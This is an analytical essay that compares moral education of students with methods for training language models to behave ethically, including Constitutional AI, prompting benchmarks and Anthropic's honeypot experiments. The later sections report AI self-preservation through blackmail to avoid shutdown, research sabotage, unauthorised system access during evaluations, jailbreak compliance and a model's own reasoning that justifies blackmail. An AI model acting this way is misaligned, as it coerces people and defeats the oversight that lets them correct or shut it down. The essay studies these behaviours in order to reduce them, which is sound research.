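Schwitzgebel next worked with two other philosophers, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, on an experiment with students. Singer is famous for arguing against factory farming. He and Cokelet had taught the ethics of eating meat and expected students to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because the subject seemed to have made so little difference to professors.

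The researchers chose meat partly because purchases are easy to count. Most philosophers who write about factory farming also agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good reflection on the subject should lead students to eat less of it, if it has any effect.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a study of 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that modern meat production makes animals suffer a great deal and that enjoying the taste isn't a good enough reason for it. They then discussed the argument for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.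 They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third reported watching all of it. The charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a poor person's life.

The classes were only partly Socratic. Rachels's article supplied the answer, and the researchers assigned no article on the other side. The teaching assistants raised objections and encouraged debate, but they taught in their usual ways, and nobody recorded how much questioning took place.

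About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The questionnaire was anonymous, but students may still have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. They had less reason to do this when buying food, because nobody had told them that researchers would look at their purchases.

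The researchers obtained 13,642 purchases made by 495 of the students with their campus cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude small snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% for students who had studied meat and still 52% for those who had studied charity. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found only one student who had clearly become vegetarian. The fall came from many students buying meat a little less often, and it showed no sign of shrinking over the several weeks of records.

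Schwitzgebel was therefore wrong about the purchases, but the result has weaknesses. Students sorted themselves into groups roughly at random in the spring courses, but less so in the autumn ones. The researchers also hadn't expected to get the card records, so they couldn't register their analysis in advance.

The researchers had planned to give each student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant and see what the student ordered. Only a third of the vouchers were used, and about 10% of the students in each group spent them on a vegetarian meal. With so few vouchers used, the true difference between the groups could have been up to about six percentage points in either direction, so this part of the experiment neither confirms the fall in meat purchases nor counts for much against it.

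The students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If the class had worked simply by convincing students that eating meat is wrong, the correlation should have been stronger. Some students may instead have acted on a belief they already held, or lost their taste for meat.

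### With and without the film

The film may have caused the whole effect, or the teaching assistants may have, since all those who taught the meat groups were vegetarians. For the 2019 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues used assistants with varied diets, most of whom were not vegetarian. All 730 students read Rachels. About half then watched the film in class and spent the remaining 39 minutes discussing it and the argument. The others saw no film and had 50 minutes of discussion, which the assistants tried to keep fairly unemotional.

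The film made no detectable difference to opinion. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw the film and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't. The researchers had no comparison group of students who weren't taught the topic, but the rise is similar to the gap between the two groups in the first experiment.

At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the film groups, 36% pledged, compared with 41% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many students may have followed one another. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across groups, and one assistant recalled a student standing up and announcing that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

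The researchers compared the philosophy students' purchases with those of 226 students who had not taken any of the three courses. The table gives, for both experiments, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, studied meat with the film | 51% | 37% |
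| 2019, studied meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

The fall in these larger purchases is striking among students who saw the film, but among those who didn't, it could easily be chance. When the researchers included purchases of every size, the figure for students who didn't see the film fell from 30% to 25%, which was barely statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the film isn't necessary for a change in behaviour. They are probably right, but only 57 students who didn't see the film and 56 who did had usable card records, far too few to tell how much the film adds.

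The two versions of the class don't cleanly separate argument from emotion. Rachels's article is about animals suffering, and a student can find it upsetting without seeing any footage. The students who didn't see the film also had 11 more minutes of discussion. Both points weaken the inference that argument alone changes opinions as well as argument plus emotion does, and that emotion may do more to change behaviour.

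Other research gives little reason to think that a film alone reduces meat eating. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had watched a film about farming and the environment were more likely to choose a vegetarian meal with a free voucher, 73% against 29%, but it had only 39 participants and recorded one meal each. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* reports larger randomised experiments with a different documentary. In the more rigorous designs, viewers did not eat less meat, even after the researchers added a pledge and a reminder email.

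The example of a vegetarian teaching assistant wasn't essential either. Purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 23% among students whose assistants ate meat, and from 30% to 23% among those whose assistants didn't. Assistants did affect the pledges, however. Across the seven courses where researchers offered the pledge, 39% of students signed it when their assistant had revealed being a vegetarian, and 22% when the assistant had revealed eating meat.

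### How long the change lasts

The Riverside records cover weeks or a few months. The best evidence on longer periods comes from economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles, where Andrew Jalil and his colleagues randomly assigned ten classes to a lecture on eating meat or a lecture on another subject. According to the Vegan Society's *Research briefing* on their 2020 paper, the chance that a meal contained meat fell by 4.6 percentage points over the first year among students who heard the lecture on meat, relative to the other classes, with the largest effect in the first semester.

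*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) then followed the same students for longer. The fall was 6.4 points in the second year and 9.7 in the third. Most of this growth came from the oldest students graduating, since they had hardly responded to the lecture. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the fall was 7.5 points in the first year, 7.9 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Ten classes is a small number to randomise, and the students who heard the lecture on meat had been eating somewhat less of it beforehand. Even so, three years of records make it unlikely that the change was only temporary.

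In the *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions don't last unless people know the reasons for them. At Occidental, the change in what students ate lasted three years, though no one questioned them about their views. They heard 25 minutes on meat and climate change and 20 on health, received a list of the plant-based meals in the dining halls, and finally heard the speaker urge them to eat less meat. Some may have remembered the reasons throughout, while others may have needed them only for the first few weeks, until ordering the vegetarian dish became a habit. The second possibility would fit Aristotle's view that people become virtuous through habit better than it would fit Socrates' view.

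The lecture and the Riverside classes produced roughly similar falls. This may mean that the discussion at Riverside added little, but the two differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. For example, the lecturer appealed to students' own health as well as to the climate, while Rachels's argument concerned only the animals.

Giving students the reasons in a pamphlet seems to achieve much less than a class. Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Hearts and Plates*, gave 685 students a pamphlet about either the treatment of farm animals or puppy breeding, then examined about 200,000 of their meals. They found no overall effect and could rule out a fall of more than about two percentage points. Small changes among men and among women disappeared within two months. A class may work better because students have to defend their views, or only because 50 minutes with a teacher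 is harder to ignore than a pamphlet.

Most attempts to change what people eat have little effect. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of 41 randomised studies by the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, reports an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. The average rose to 0.2 when the researchers added studies that narrowly missed their standards for rigour. Less rigorous designs thus tend to give larger effects, which is a reason to expect the Riverside figures to shrink somewhat in a repeat with full random assignment.

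### Persuasion or reasoning

The Riverside classes changed what students did when they thought no teacher was watching. None of the research on classroom dilemmas provides nearly as strong evidence of such a change. But the classes argued for one conclusion and the researchers measured whether students moved towards it, so the result doesn't show that the students became better at moral reasoning.

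A student who is persuaded by an argument because it is good is reasoning. But a skilful teacher might have got similar results with a bad argument, and nobody tested this. In the first Riverside study, all the meat groups were assigned the same ten pages, yet agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one teaching assistant's students to 59% among another's. The lower figure is about what the researchers found among students who had not studied the subject at all. The quality of Rachels's argument can't explain that range. The assistants whose students agreed more may have helped them understand the argument, or may just have been more likeable.

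The charity groups' results are another reason for caution. Their week followed the same plan, with an equally well-known article, but they were no more inclined than the meat groups to condemn spending on luxuries, and less willing to say that they planned to avoid it. They may have resented the challenge, or realised for the first time how much Singer was asking of them. Alternatively, a week on meat may have made the other students readier to give things up in general, which would be a kind of transfer. Each group was the only comparison for the other, so the data can't separate these explanations.

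The questionnaire also covered casual sex and illegal music downloads, and the two groups gave similar answers about both. Studying the ethics of eating meat therefore didn't make students stricter about everything. The similar answers are weak evidence of how the students reasoned, because understanding an argument about animal suffering gives them no particular reason to change their minds about downloading music.

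A more useful question would be whether students applied the same reason to new cases, which is part of Hills's account of understanding. In the United States, nearly all pork and chicken comes from factory farms, but lamb usually doesn't. A student who had grasped Rachels's argument would give up chicken sandwiches before lamb, and might begin to wonder about eggs from caged hens. The researchers counted lamb as red meat, together with beef and pork, and eggs as vegetarian, so we can't tell from the receipts whether any student made these distinctions.

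## Self-critique and advice on ethical dilemmas

Researchers who train a language model have more control than the Riverside researchers had over their students, because they choose the examples it learns from. They can train one model on examples of good conduct and another on the same examples with moral reasons added, then see which behaves better in new situations. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a similar experiment in 2026. The experiment drew on a method the company introduced in 2022, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers.

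### Constitutional AI

Developers of chatbots used to rely on people to judge which of two answers was less harmful, and they needed tens of thousands of these judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced them with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They began with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would usually go along with a bad request. The first stage of their method has four steps:

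1. The model drafts an answer to a request that somebody wrote to provoke bad behaviour. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. An instruction tells the model to point out ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law.
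3. A further instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking, because it invades the neighbour's privacy and could get the user into legal trouble.
4. The researchers place the revised answer directly after the original request and fine-tune a model on a large number of these pairs.

The researchers repeated the second and third steps four times for each of about 183,000 requests, drawing a principle at random each time. They also mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

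In the second stage, a judge model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices guide reinforcement learning. Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also explained its refusals, whereas the earlier models had often declined to discuss a subject. But the test conversations resembled those in training, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether the behavior transfers to different kinds of conversations.

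The critique step partly resembles Socratic questioning, since the model has to find the fault in its own answer. But the instruction assumes there is a fault and lists the kinds to look for, whereas Socrates could in principle have found no fault with Euthyphro's definition. There are also no follow-up questions to challenge a poor critique.

### Where the critiques go

The fine-tuned model trains only on the requests and the revised answers, not on the critiques, so it learns to produce immediately what another model produced after criticism. The revised answer about the wifi mentions privacy, but the model could learn to repeat that by rote. Over so many requests it may well learn something more general, but the method doesn't require it to.

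Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without critiquing them first, to test whether the critiques were needed. Critiques improved small models' revisions but made almost no difference for large models. In samples from their largest model, the researchers found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. If a revision improves even when its critique is wrong, the improvement probably comes from the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

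Models trained for too long with reinforcement learning had a different problem. They added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to provocative requests. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, but then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Such reassurance suits someone in distress, but nothing in the question suggested distress. The model had evidently learned that warm language scores well, but not when it is appropriate. Bai and colleagues thought that rewording the principles and making the judge's scores less extreme reduced the problem.

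### Telling a model to find its mistakes

Self-critique might still help a model that uses it while answering. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of prompting four models from 2025, without any further training. In one method, called Self-Correct, the model answers a moral question, is told to check its answer for mistakes, and then answers again. It goes through this loop up to three times.

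Another, called Thought Experiment, is the closest to Socratic questioning in this group of studies, although the model questions itself. The model writes questions about how the case would change if the facts were different, including questions about intent, harm and consent. It then answers them, writes three summaries, picks the best one and gives a verdict.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference answers on two datasets. ETHICS consists of short descriptions of behaviour, which the model must label acceptable or unacceptable. Scruples consists of real disputes from an internet forum, and the model must choose among five answers about who is at fault.

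| | ETHICS, direct answer | ETHICS, Self-Correct | ETHICS, Thought Experiment | Scruples, direct answer | Scruples, Self-Correct | Scruples, Thought Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 49 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94 | 73 | 82 | 55 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 79 | 72 | 35 | 41 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88 | 74 | 85 | 49 | 44 | 39 |

Self-Correct lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, and Thought Experiment lowered it in all eight. Self-Correct probably lowered accuracy because most of the first answers on ETHICS were right, so a model told to find mistakes had to invent them. If Claude's first answers were right in 94 cases out of 100, as when it answered directly, it must have abandoned at least 21 correct verdicts to finish with 73 right, and 27 if it also corrected all six of its errors. It did this without being given a new fact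 or argument, like a sycophantic model that changes its answer when a user merely says it is wrong. Self-Correct raised accuracy only for Gemini on Scruples, the comparison in which the direct answers were least accurate.

The researchers also made small edits to 200 ETHICS scenarios, and half of the edits should reverse the verdict. When GPT-4.1 answered directly, its accuracy was 3.5 points lower on the edited versions than the originals. The gap was 11 points with Self-Correct and 12 with Thought Experiment. One edit changed "put shampoo in her coffee" to "put sugar in her coffee", and a model using Self-Correct got the harmless version wrong. Extra deliberation seems to have made the models less sensitive to the details that determine the verdict.

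Thought Experiment did better on WildJailbreak, a set of requests worded to hide their purpose and get around a model's safeguards. GPT-4.1 complied with 49% of the harmful requests when answering directly and 16% when using Thought Experiment. The prompts for this task included instructions to consider whether the request was safe and to refuse if it wasn't, so the model didn't have to raise the question of safety itself. Self-Correct made three of the four models comply more often.

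These results come from one generic wording of each method, and Thomas and colleagues note that a better design might work. Because the long methods are expensive, the researchers ran them on only 50 to 100 ETHICS scenarios per model, compared with 850 or more for the short ones. The program that extracted verdicts from the models' text may also have misread some of the longer answers. Still, small samples are unlikely to explain a fall of 21 points.

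Research on models' internal states suggests why an instruction to be more moral can change an answer without improving the judgment behind it. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that simple instructions, such as a request not to be biased, improved models' answers but did little to change the signs of immorality in their hidden states, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that self-correction prompts shift these states in much the same direction as "steering", in which researchers push the states directly towards a chosen kind of output. Applying the shift without the prompt often changed behaviour more than the prompt had. This evidence suggests that the prompts push models towards a certain kind of answer more than they lead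 models to re-examine their reasons.

### Declining to blackmail

By 2025, developers were using models as agents to send emails, edit files and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic tested how agents from several companies behaved in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model reads in its company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the models in these tests scored well on ordinary evaluations of safety and judgment. They misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

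A scenario like this is called a honeypot evaluation, because it offers the model a chance to misbehave in pursuit of its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train away this behaviour. Most of the relevant experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three honeypots, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

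The researchers first tried the obvious approach of training the model on examples of good behaviour. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test, and the researchers collected about 10,000 replies in which the model resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these replies lowered misbehaviour only to 15%. Imitation did surprisingly poorly, since it should work well when the test resembles the training.

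The researchers then generated new replies to the honeypots with an extra instruction. The most successful version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the new model saw only the replies. Again they kept only replies that resisted the temptation, but these were more likely to discuss the ethics. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

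Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples with admirable reasoning work better than examples of good behaviour alone. They probably do, but the extra instruction changed more than the reasoning. In one reply written without it, a model that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and might have unpredictable effects. In a reply written with it, a model that could falsify performance data discusses its obligations at greater length, and also decides to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through the proper channels. The second reply therefore shows better conduct as well as better reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues describe generating new replies, whereas Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, describes rewriting the replies to include deliberation, which suggests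 that the conduct stayed the same.

### Advising people instead

In the researchers' next set of examples, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. The set contained no honeypots, but three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot replies with ethical reasoning.

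| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | none | 22% |
| Declining honeypots | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of replies, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

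The last row is the best evidence of transfer so far, because the test differs from the training in several ways at once. In training, the model only discusses someone else's dilemma, whereas in the test it faces its own, has tools, and isn't asked for its moral opinion. Memorised verdicts about users' problems would not have applied there. Training the model on what to say also changed what it did, so the result bears on the gap between what a model says and how it acts.

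The advice-trained model also did best overall on an earlier version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The models trained on honeypots improved little on that assessment. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

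### How Anthropic wrote the advice

Claude itself produced the advice, in six steps:

1. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, by now a much longer document than the list of 2022, into sections.
2. For each section, Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly serious problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated material.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
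4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it, for instance by making it sound more like something a person would type.
5. Claude answered the message, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reviewed the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out steps to see which ones mattered. Without the fourth step, misbehaviour was 2%, too close to the full method's result to count as a real difference. Without the sixth, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

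The sixth step is much like the 2022 critique and revision, but it uses a whole section of the constitution instead of a single principle. Both methods train the model on the rewritten answer but not on the review that led to it. The answers are much fuller than in 2022. In the example that the researchers chose at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response.

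Claude declines to name a figure, because the decision depends on knowledge it doesn't have and belongs to the people responsible for the grid. It suggests letting the system act alone when a measure is easy to reverse, and requiring human approval when the measure could cause a serious outage. It also asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and whether the delay comes from the limit or from a slow approval process. This is closer to Socratic questioning than anything in Constitutional AI, but Claude asks the questions, and nobody asks it to defend its own view.

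### One model's reasoning before and after

Kutasov and colleagues quote passages from the blackmail test that show how the advice training changed the model's reasoning. In the test, an employee called Kyle is about to wipe a model whose assigned goal is to serve American interests. Before the training, a typical model reasons that it can't serve its goal if it is wiped, so it should use Kyle's affair against him. It recognises that this could count as blackmail, but calls it an ethical grey area and decides that the goal matters more.

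After the training, the model considers five options. It rejects blackmail because that would mean using private information to coerce someone to ensure its own survival. It also rejects telling Kyle's superiors about the affair, since the affair has nothing to do with the technical decision. It considers raising concerns about the rushed timetable, but notes that the company's leaders have already approved the plan. It concludes that it should accept the shutdown, and adds that people should shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them to avoid being shut down.

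The earlier model already knew that blackmail was morally doubtful, so the training changed how much weight that fact carried against the goal rather than supplying a missing fact. The later passage also cites details that ought to matter, above all whether the people ordering the shutdown had the authority to do so. One could test whether the model relies on this detail by rewriting the emails so that Kyle is acting without permission. Reporting him to the company's leaders would then be the right response, though blackmail would still be wrong.

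In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the original Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the name shouldn't matter. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. If the advice taught the model why sabotage is wrong, changing the name should make little difference after training.

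"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation a user can read. In the advice and honeypot examples, the researchers turned off extended thinking, the private working that some models write before they answer. The passages therefore show what the model learned to write, which may differ from what led it to accept the shutdown. The researchers measured misbehaviour by counting actions, so the fall in misbehaviour doesn't depend on whether the explanations are accurate.

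### Did Claude learn why?

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. By the end of their post, they state this as a lesson, that the model "must learn why that behavior makes sense". The ablation supports this less than it seems to. Claude's answers before the final rewrite were also advice, written under an instruction to follow the constitution. They very likely contained reasons too, yet training on them achieved almost nothing, so having reasons in the examples isn't enough.

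The rewrite may have given better reasons, but it could also have changed what Claude recommended, how cautious it was, or how firmly it put human oversight first. The researchers could test how much the reasons matter by deleting them from the rewritten answers, keeping the recommendations, and training a model on the shortened answers. If that model still behaved well, the recommendations would account for most of the good behavior. Nobody has reported this experiment on the advice data.

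The advice also differed from the test more in format than in subject matter. To generate the situations, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and then asked for principles relevant to that problem. The power-grid example is about how far automated systems should act without human approval, which is also at issue when a model resists being shut down. A model could pass all three honeypots by learning to stay within its authority and leave big decisions to the people in charge. That habit is useful and does carry over to new situations, but it falls well short of understanding why blackmail wrongs Kyle. Dilemmas on other subjects, such as breaking a promise to a friend, would better test how widely the model can apply its reasoning.

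Giving moral reasons in training may be an efficient way to make good behaviour transfer to new situations, but changes that add no moral reasons also help. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests and made the developer's standing instructions more varied. The tools were useless for the task, but scores on the honeypots improved slightly but significantly faster. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits directly also produced good behaviour across different subjects and kinds of test.

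*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that much smaller models also generalise a behaviour better when the training includes the reason for it. This makes Anthropic's result more credible. However, the behaviours studied were concern for animal welfare, resistance to being shut down, and putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box. If a reason can help a model resist shutdown in new situations or apply a formatting rule outside mathematics, then it helps behaviour spread whether or not the behaviour is good. Wider transfer is therefore evidence that the model has learned something general, but not that it has learned something moral.

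The honeypots are few, and all are fictional. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of transfer. A model may also learn to recognise this kind of story as a test. Claude Sonnet 4 can't have read about the scenarios beforehand, because its initial training ended before Anthropic published them, but later models may have. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the published scenarios with four newer models and concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios.

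Events in 2026 came closer to a real test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It also discusses a fourth, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had removed the models' cyber safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames poor operational security. But it also blames two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

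The second fault is very close to what the honeypots were meant to detect. Kutasov and colleagues had written in May that Anthropic was using their methods on every model released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so the models in these incidents had probably trained on this kind of material. Motivated reasoning is a particular worry when teaching models to give reasons, because a model that argues well can also find arguments for the action that completes its task.

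## Explaining principles without questioning

A developer could tell a model the reasons, as the lecturer at Occidental College did with students, instead of training it to reason through users' dilemmas. Questioning is mainly meant to make learners produce reasons themselves. If a model that has only read the reasons does just as well in new situations, questioning isn't what makes moral training work.

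Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution partly to supply such reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare clear rules with good judgment as ways of guiding a model. Rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but their writers can't foresee every situation. Judgment copes better with unforeseen situations, though it is harder for outsiders to check. Askell and Carlsmith mostly favour judgment, and they try to explain the rules they keep. They hope Claude will understand its circumstances so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself". Anyone who could do that would have the last two abilities on Hills's list, which involve new reasons and new conclusions.

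They also think that training a model on a rule teaches it more than the rule. Suppose a developer trains Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the user. Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way on other subjects. The same examples could equally teach it to take distress seriously, and an explanation of the rule might determine which lesson it learns.

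### Documents about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues taught models the constitution by giving them things to read about it. They began with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as a chatbot. Claude wrote the reading material in four stages:

1. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It split each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast with a sceptical view of AI progress. This gave several thousand subtypes.
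3. It drafted several documents of each subtype, with the constitution in front of it.
4. A fresh copy of Claude reviewed each draft against the constitution and rewrote it.

The instructions asked for a range of tones, including some criticism of the constitution. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think discussion lets the model explore the details instead of treating them as orders.

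The researchers trained the base model to predict these documents word by word, as in its earlier training. They then trained it briefly on ordinary chat transcripts so that it would answer like an assistant, not to teach it values. A collection of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection with more emphasis on stories about good AIs lowered it from 65% to 19%. Adding documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the most the researchers tried.

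This is real transfer, since the constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenario and the model went from reading documents to acting as an agent. But the advice data almost eliminated misbehaviour with about a hundredth of the text. That suggests models learn more from producing reasons than from reading them, though it doesn't prove it, because the experiments differed in other ways. The advice data was used to train a finished Claude Sonnet 4, while the documents were used to train a model with hardly any chat training. The advice scores were also averaged across three honeypots.

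### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Some of the documents were fiction, meant to counter what Claude had learned from stories about badly behaved AIs. In their first test, Kutasov and colleagues showed a base model the constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that followed it. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

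A later set of about 12,000 stories narrated what the main character was thinking. Many described difficult everyday conversations in which the AI set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. When the researchers added these stories to the other documents, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

The narration was meant to teach the reasons for good conduct along with the conduct. But Kutasov and colleagues concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. In that case, the model may only have learned what usually happens next in a story about an AI. One could check by training another model on the same stories with the characters' thoughts removed and their actions kept.

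### Reading works better than a catechism

The researchers also converted each set of documents into conversations. For each document, Claude wrote a question that the document answered. In the new training example, a user asked that question and the assistant replied with a lightly reworded version of the document, so the content was almost the same in both formats.

Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas conversations mostly teach them how to use facts they already have. Training on unfamiliar answers may even teach a model that the assistant makes things up when users ask about this subject.

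This is the closest the document experiments come to testing question and answer, and the question-and-answer format did worse. But each question came with an answer to learn, as in a catechism. Nobody challenged the assistant's reply or asked it to apply a principle to a new case. The result is evidence against teaching a model its principles by having it recite them, but has little bearing on Socratic questioning.

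### Recalling the constitution and acting on it

A model could learn to recite the constitution and still ignore it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different collections of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised the constitution's content rather than simply memorising it.

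The link with blackmail is the more persuasive part, because that test doesn't ask about the constitution. But the collections differed in size as well as content. A larger collection contains more facts about the constitution and more descriptions of AIs behaving well, so recall and behaviour would improve together even if the model only copied the described behaviour and never used the facts to decide how to act.

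In a later experiment, reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions. This also suggests that better recall doesn't lead directly to better answers. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why only recall improved.

Knowledge of a document's reasons should show in cases where the reasons and the wording call for different actions. A model that has only memorised "don't undermine human oversight" would obey any human who claimed to be in charge. A model that understood that oversight exists so people can catch and correct a faulty AI would check whether this person had the authority to do so. The blackmail test can't distinguish these models because the people ordering the shutdown do have that authority.

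Oversight is an awkward subject for such a test in any case. Askell and Carlsmith explain at length why Claude should accept oversight, but they also want Claude to keep accepting it even if someone convinces it that ethics requires otherwise. This is reasonable, because an AI with faulty values might find faulty arguments convincing. But a model trained as they intend would accept legitimate oversight whatever it thought of the reasons, so its acceptance is poor evidence that it understood them.

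### "What does Claude think?"

After training on the documents, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". They take this as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the character called Claude. They found the same gap after training on good answers in line with the constitution, and even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

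An atheist who has studied theology can explain well what a Catholic should think about divorce without believing it. Emler's students did much the same when they answered as left-wing radicals. Documents that describe Claude from the outside may teach a model about Claude in the same way that biographies taught it about Napoleon. The model would still have to learn that the documents describe it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in stories that gave the AI another name, which points to the same weakness.

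Such a model may be able to explain a verdict, but its answers to the two questions are conflicting evidence on whether it judges the verdict true, as Hills requires. The gap is therefore a useful measure, and more developers could report it. A small gap wouldn't prove that the model believes what it says, since a model can also learn to recite answers in the first person.

### Whether the effect survives further training

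Developers normally follow this stage with extensive reinforcement learning, which could erase what the model learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One was not trained on the documents. The other three were, and each was then trained on a different kind of data: ordinary transcripts, examples of harmless behaviour, or good answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in situations designed to reward harmlessness.

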